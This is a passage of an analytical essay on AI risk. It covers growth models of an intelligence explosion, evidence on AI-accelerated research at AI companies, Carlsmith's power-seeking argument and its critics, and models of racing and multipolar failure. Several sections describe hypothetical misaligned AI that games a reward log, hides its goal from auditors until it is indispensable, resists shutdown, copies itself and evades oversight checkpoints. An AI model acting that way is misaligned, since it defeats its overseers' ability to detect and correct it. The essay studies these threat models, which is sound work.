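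The growth model can include computing power as well as labour. Suppose that research effort depends equally on both, so that it equals the square root of their product. When software quality doubles and the stock of chips stays the same, the AI workforce doubles but effort rises by only 41%. This halves the effective value of r, from 1.2 to 0.6 for example. With an original r of 1.2, progress would accelerate only if labour had a weight of more than 83%. If labour and computing power cannot replace each other at all, as with drivers and lorries, extra AI researchers soon add nothing.

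One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Algorithmic improvements have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the effective supply of experiments grows along with the workforce and r returns to 1.2. Researchers who are better at choosing experiments would also waste fewer of them. The reply is weaker if the important ideas show their value only in models about as large as the best current ones, because a company can run very few experiments of that size at a time.

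In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could substitute labour for computing power in research. In their baseline model the two were good substitutes, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were complements, which would probably prevent one. Both models covered the same companies and years, so the result depended on what counted as an experiment.

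More recent evidence comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's series of reports on its own research. The September edition describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. In August, security restrictions cut the chips allocated to work on one class of models by 59%, and other projects took up about 85% of the freed chips, as would be expected if chips were scarce.

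Even if compute is scarce, however, it is not necessarily the only constraint on research. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep their best coding agents for three months. If compute were their only constraint, they should have refused to trade any of it for more labour. The questions were hypothetical, though, and concerned agents that help people at today's scale, not a vast AI workforce sharing a fixed number of chips.

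### Slower loops, and no loop at all

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI also helped supply them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three loops in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and the machines in them.

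The loops run at different speeds. A company can start using a better training method within days, but chipmakers have to manufacture a better chip before anyone can use it, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect explosions that depend on hardware to start more gradually, but they think these could eventually become very fast, and could happen even if the software loop alone slows down. In the example above, with labour and computing power equally important, software alone gave an effective r of 0.6. If each doubling of software quality also led, through the other two loops, to a doubling of the stock of chips, computing power would double and the AI workforce would grow fourfold, because there would be twice as many chips and each could run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then rise about 2.8-fold (the square root of 4 × 2),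 and the effective r would be 1.8.

They estimate that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the software, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. Those limits are therefore unlikely to stop the process early, but money, electricity, construction time and politics could each stop it much sooner.

AI could also exceed human ability without a feedback loop. Companies have for years trained better models by spending more on chips, data and staff, and if this continues, models will pass human performance on one kind of task after another. This route requires no assumption about r, but it does require investment to keep growing, and funds are too limited for it to grow at the recent rate for very long. If models reach human level this way before the money runs out, people will have had more warning than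 in a software explosion, and a series of weaker systems to learn from.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

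That is a tenfold increase every year. At this pace, the horizon would go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. The steady-scaling route could therefore also be quick, if the trend holds and performance on such tasks carries over to real jobs.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is not new. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on a revised set. The sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the public record looks more like steady exponential growth than accelerating growth. Several measures of progress did accelerate in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers an explanation that does not involve a feedback loop. The acceleration came around the time that companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.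 Companies train these models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

The trend seems solid. In November, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

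The trend cannot provide a value for r, because spending on chips and staff rose throughout the period and nobody knows how much better the software has to become for the horizon to double. If r is above 1, the doubling time should eventually shorten, but only once AI does most of the research. A steady trend today is therefore consistent with r above or below 1.

The horizon also mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. When METR added some tasks that require judgment, the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is very close to what the AI Futures Model means by research taste, so this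 evidence suggests that the skill that matters most for a fully automated loop is also one of the least developed.

Real work is harder than benchmarks as well. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of a few hours, not 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is widening. The overestimate is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their horizon at least doubled in those seven months, though METR's trend implies it should have almost quadrupled. Naam's comparison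 uses a stricter standard, 80% success, at which progress from June to October was much slower than the forecasts.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Benchmarks don't measure how much models contribute to research, which is what r concerns. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

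METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this finding.

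Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on its method, and came to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR also conceded that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader of the report redrew its graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the points quite well. Such a jump could have a cause other than AI doing research.

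Outsiders cannot resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

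Even if the estimate is right and AI has made progress nearly twice as fast, that would not mean r is above 1. In the growth model, with λ at 0.8 and β at 1, a 2.2-fold rise in research effort makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. With r at 0.8, the gain would fade as ideas got harder to find, unless AI took over more of the work or the company added more chips and people. An explosion and a large but temporary boost would look the same for the first year or so. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see whether progress kept accelerating after automation was complete, with the supply of chips held roughly constant.

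Staff surveys add little evidence about how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In a separate survey of AI use by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

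Code is easier to count, but researchers disagree about what the amount of code implies about research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. The reported increase is far larger. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) concluded that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. When code takes less effort to produce, people write code that they would once have considered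 not worth the trouble, so I expect the eightfold figure to overstate the gain.

 

AI can write much more of a company's code without significantly speeding up its AI progress. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet in October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, so steady scaling can explain the score without a feedback loop.

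A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview summarised in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He said that recursive self-improvement, the industry's term for AI helping to build its successors, was driving the recent leap in the company's models. Both accounts may be true, since AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making models arrive any faster, and things may have changed in the meantime. But the October report deserves more weight because, unlike the interview, it contained measurements. Even the steady index provides little evidence about r, which describes research that AI does entirely by itself. Google was far from that point, since people were involved in 88% of code changes.

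OpenAI's agents have not reached that point either. By mid-August they did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. In October, their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

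## The argument that misaligned AI would seize power

An intelligence explosion would quickly produce very capable AI systems, but capability alone gives a system no reason to act against people. According to the power-seeking argument, a system would have such a reason if it planned well in pursuit of goals nobody meant to give it. This would not require malice or a sudden jump in intelligence.

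### From an unintended goal to a takeover

Suppose a retailer puts an AI system in charge of its deliveries and trains it by rewarding a high on-time rate in the delivery log. The company wants parcels to arrive on time. The system might acquire that goal or a similar one, such as making the log show on-time arrivals, because both would have earned the same rewards in training. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares this difficulty to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

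The next step, on which Bostrom's case also relied, is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Whether the delivery system's goal concerns parcels or the log, it will do better with more computing power, more money and more authority over staff, and it will achieve nothing once someone switches it off. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

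A system that understands its situation may also have a reason to hide the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats this understanding as a precondition of the argument: some systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. If the delivery system knows that auditors are checking the log, its best plan is to leave the log alone until the company depends on it too heavily to remove it. Tests would then fail to expose it, as in the second part of Christiano's story. (Experimenters have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models.)

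By the time people notice the problem, they may be unable to correct it. The system may have copied itself elsewhere, hired people who do not know whom they are working for, or gained control of equipment that is too essential to turn off.

None of these steps is inevitable. Some systems may not pursue power, even though it is useful for most goals. If the delivery system's goal covers only today's parcels, it has little to gain from a plot that takes years, and following the rules may be easier. Analogies with other species are also inconclusive. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, but chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, Carlsmith notes that people can shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

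### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. The structure resembles the AND gates in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, with probabilities added. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the deadline for the premises because many readers could expect to be alive then.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls "APS systems", which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that their model covers what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game.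 APS systems need not be superintelligent.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
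| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Anyone filling in the table today would probably raise the first two numbers. In 2021 it was reasonable to give a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build APS systems within half a century. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was that companies might automate most work with collections of narrow tools that do not plan. Since then, AI companies have built agents that plan and carry out hours of work, and they use these agents for their own research.

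The third premise requires that alignment be hard and that misaligned systems look good enough for someone to use them. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But people only need systems that do not seek power in the circumstances those systems encounter, and developers can limit what a system can do and where they use it. Tests would also expose many faulty systems before deployment unless the systems deceived their testers, and Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be. However, profit or a competitor's imminent release may lead a company to deploy a system that it suspects is unsafe.

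The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and give people warning. He still thought the premise more likely than not, because many organisations, some of them careless, will be able to run such systems, and governments have a poor record of coordinating on problems like climate change.

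A trillion-dollar disaster would still fall far short of permanently disempowering humanity. Before the damage went that far, people could recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system. They have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. Correction could still fail if AI improves too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents. It could also fail if safe systems cost more or do less than unsafe ones, which would put careful organisations at a disadvantage, including those trying to contain the damage. Weighing these considerations, Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a probability of 40%.

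The sixth premise could be false if the AI systems that took over had good goals. Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to recognise what is right. Carlsmith doubts it because a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. They also imply a 14% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion-dollar disaster, so humanity recovers in most of the futures where that happens. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers in which one of the premises is false, such as when someone builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

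### How far the total moves

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the separate premises. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming could account for nearly all of the change. If the first two premises are treated as certain, the original probabilities for the other four multiply to 9.9%, without any change in how dangerous the systems are assumed to be.

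Small differences on several premises can together change the total a lot. Raising either of the 40% figures to 50% brings the total from 5.1% to 6.4%, and raising either 65% to 75% brings it to 5.9%. Neither change would alter anyone's view of the danger. But someone ten points more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first five premises would get 12%, almost seven times the 1.8% that someone ten points more optimistic would get. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood.

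Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's post *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) now lists twelve reviewers, including philosophers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. In 2023, 21 superforecasters also gave probabilities. One of the twelve reviewers was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put the risk at 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's original figure, and thought this was probably too low.

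Soares used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has only three premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable. | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe. | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | 77% |

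Timelines account for very little of the gap. Replacing Carlsmith's figure in the first row with Soares's 85% would raise Carlsmith's total only to 6%. The largest disagreement is in the third row, over whether people could still recover after deploying misaligned systems. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to defeat everyone else outright, and to gain this ability abruptly, because a nearly correct design for a microscopic weapon is useless. Carlsmith replies, much as Christiano does in objecting to sudden jumps, that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that AI systems that could almost build such weapons might first do many other impressive things that would alert people. The disagreement is therefore partly about takeoff speed, which is not part of any of the premises.

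### Long chains and separate routes

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people may estimate those probabilities badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls one such error the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone splits an event into many stages and gives each a moderate probability without properly imagining that the earlier stages have already happened, so the product is small.

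An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, premises three to five each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who estimates each premise separately will give it 45%, and multiplying the three estimates gives 9%. The correct probability that all three are true is 26%, the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³. Each true premise is evidence that alignment is hard, so the conditional probabilities should rise with each premise, from 45% to 72% to 79%.

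Carlsmith knew of this problem and put the fourth premise at 65% partly because the two before it would already have come true. But he put the fifth at 40%. The lower figure is defensible because permanent disempowerment is a much bigger event than a trillion dollars of damage, but a world that had failed to prevent the damage would probably also be bad at containing it. If the fifth premise were also 65%, the overall probability would be 8.3%.

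Adding stages also tends to lower the final probability, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%. The check is weak, as Carlsmith admits, because someone who already has a final figure in mind will tend to choose probabilities that reproduce it.

A critic can also calculate the risk from the conditions for safety. In Carlsmith's version, a catastrophe happens only if several things all go wrong, but lasting safety might also require several things to go right. Suppose it needs a technical solution, its adoption by every leading developer and a way to stop everyone else, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of all three is 51%, which leaves a 49% risk. Both methods are legitimate, and with consistent probabilities they would give the same answer. In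 practice, people are moderately confident about each item on whichever list they are given, so their estimate depends largely on which list they get.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala raised a related objection that such chains leave out other routes to catastrophe. He complained that most discussion followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Refuting one step of that story shows only that the catastrophe will not happen in that way. The full analysis, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), covers several routes to dangerous levels of power. An AI could improve itself or speed up its own thinking. It could also benefit from a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has enough computers to run huge numbers of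 copies as soon as the software works. Many systems could also gain power together.

Earlier writers had concentrated on a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala also considered a lesser *major strategic advantage*, which would be enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. An AI with this lesser advantage could wreck civilisation even if it was itself destroyed in the process.

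If there are five independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 23%. If all five depend on the same condition, such as an unsolved alignment problem, that chance could be as low as 5%. Sotala's routes are not mutually exclusive, and in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala noted that an AI could acquire power gradually and later find a way to make itself far more powerful. A long list of routes is a good reason not to dismiss the risk when one route is refuted, but it does not show how much higher the total probability should be. The criticism applies only partly to Carlsmith, whose fifth premise already covers takeovers by one system or many, by force or through trade.

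Stories can distort judgment in the opposite direction, because people can rate a detailed chain of events as likelier than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Soares, for example, describes tiny machines that spread silently into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Soares offers this as one illustration of a large class of possible attacks, so the argument doesn't depend on these particular machines. But Carlsmith observed that stories of a sudden takeover become much harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. If most of the attacks in the class rely on the same few technologies, the class is smaller than it looks.

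Carlsmith was similarly suspicious of the six premises because together they felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. Carlsmith also conceded that the friends and colleagues who discussed the subject most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### Superintelligence or normal technology

MIRI holds the most pessimistic of the prominent positions. *The Problem* (2024) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals because they grow the system through training rather than design it in detail.

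This claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody builds anything dangerous by 2070. The gap between the two is therefore smaller than it seems, but still very large. If the first two premises are granted, Carlsmith's other numbers give only about 10%.

MIRI's first premise is that AI will not stop at human level. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to being able to beat any human. Human brains face limits that computers don't, such as the width of the birth canal, while connecting more chips can be enough to give an AI more computing power.

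The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that games are a misleading guide because chance limits performance in many real tasks, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people working in teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

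The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that forecasting ability has a limit but sees no reason to place it at the level of today's best humans. Observers in 1980 might have placed it at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later surpassed. This is a good reply to the general claim, but it does less to show that any AI will be good enough at everything to win a conflict with the rest of the world.

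Narayanan and Kapoor's more important argument applies even if AI capabilities increase indefinitely, which they accept is probable. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power to give an AI system, and they can limit it with methods that engineers already use, such as restricted access, audits, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Organisations also extend trust in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible steals them from the shop, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. On this view, a system with crudely wrong goals never gets enough power to cause a catastrophe.

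The AI Futures Project objects that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting illness, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes largely from software that only an institution could buy and install. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

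Extending trust in stages also works only if good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in major ones, and a patient, deceptive system would behave well until it was given a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can detect it by looking inside the system and using other AI, and that any deceptive system they miss still has to get past the defences of banks, power grids and governments. The AI Futures Project supports such controls for AI near human level but doubts that they would hold against much more capable AI, just as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Swoboda and colleagues add that tools for looking inside AI systems can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

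The argument about trust therefore works well for systems that misbehave clumsily, but much less well for systems that wait for a better opportunity to misbehave. Whether it holds for those systems depends on whether developers improve at detecting deception faster than AI systems improve at deceiving them, and neither side of the debate can yet show which will happen.

Swoboda and colleagues examined three popular arguments against taking existential risk from AI seriously, and found none of them sufficient to dismiss it. The "checkpoints" argument bears most directly on Carlsmith's premises. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, automate the economy that supplies it and give it access to weapons, and they could refuse at any point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that people should not build a doomsday computer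 if it would be dangerous. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

The reply is that a superintelligence could earn money, persuade people, break into networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to stop it. This is partly true by definition, since superintelligence includes superior skill at evading people. The reply applies less to the weaker systems in Carlsmith's argument, which may excel only at certain tasks, so the later checkpoints could still work for them. Swoboda and colleagues consider the earliest checkpoint the most promising, but it would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

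A second argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and greed, so reducing those would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this is either doubtful or trivial. Harm could come from researchers who each acted sensibly without knowing what the others were doing. If that also counts as a human failing, so does every accident with any technology, and people would still have to study the extreme scenarios to know which failings to correct. The third argument, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, concerns priorities and would not change any of Carlsmith's six estimates even if it were right.

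Some critics object to putting numbers on the risk at all. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims and speculative calculations, but little attention to the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold.

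The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war does not fit the contrast, because estimates of its risk also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the annual risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. The project also warns against treating great uncertainty as evidence of safety, as many people did in the first weeks of Covid-19. Both points are fair, but forecasters of nuclear war can study eighty years of crises that might have led to one, whereas Carlsmith and Soares had no such record. Nothing that has happened since can show whose total was more accurate.

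## Models of races and of power seized by a few

Carlsmith's argument depends on someone deploying an AI system they suspect is unsafe, partly because a competitor may be about to release one. Competition can lead every company to take a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid, because a careful company achieves little by losing to a careless one. For this reason, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races as making other dangers worse rather than as a separate danger.

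### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

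A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. A weak team can win by dropping its precautions when µ is small, but this seldom makes up for a lack of skill when µ is large.

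Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and the teams' capabilities turn out to be 0.9 and 0.6. Their choices depend on what they know. In each case below, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

- *Neither team knows any capability, even its own.* If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning is worth s to it. The cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s is 0.5, so both teams choose that. The stronger team wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.
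- *Each team knows only its own capability.* Each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.45 and wins, with a 55% chance of disaster.
- *Both teams know both capabilities.* The stronger team chooses the highest safety at which its rival has nothing to gain by overtaking it. This equals its lead divided by e, or 0.3. The rival could match the resulting score only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

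The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have had, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

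Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When µ, the importance of skill, is 8 and enmity is at its maximum, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%.

Less enmity always reduces the danger but may not remove it. When two teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 1, the risk falls towards 33% as enmity disappears. A team that noticeably raised its safety would lose to a weaker rival that had taken even fewer precautions, so it skimps on safety even though it hardly minds losing.

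Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of capabilities is the safest condition. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to take risks. AI companies now publish test scores for their models, which puts them nearer to the case where all capabilities are known. The race model covers only information about capability, so it gives no reason to keep inspectors from checking a rival's precautions, and such checks could make an agreement possible.

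These results depend on strong assumptions: the first team to finish takes the whole prize, every precaution slows a team down, and teams choose once, with no laws, no binding agreements and no small accidents to learn from. If customers avoided unsafe products, precautions could help a team win. In other ways the model is too optimistic, since it assumes that any team can eliminate its risk by taking enough precautions and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages indicate the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

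### Companies that nobody can steer

Unlike the race model, the Production Web scenario has nobody who chooses how careful to be. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that can manage a company's staff and recommend business decisions. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind, so automation spreads through most jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

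Meanwhile, goods become very cheap. Competition law in the story judges companies by their effect on consumers, so nobody can prove harm in court. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

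Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their rules to attract the new companies. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. On this view, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would change little, and governments would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

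One reader of the post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel. I think the ending is a bigger problem. The owners of these companies need oxygen too, and competition alone does not explain why they would let their own companies use it up. Critch answers that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that nobody can read or correct. Competition is a good explanation of why people would hand over the work, but the story also relies on misalignment to explain why they could never take it back.

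### Selection among AI systems

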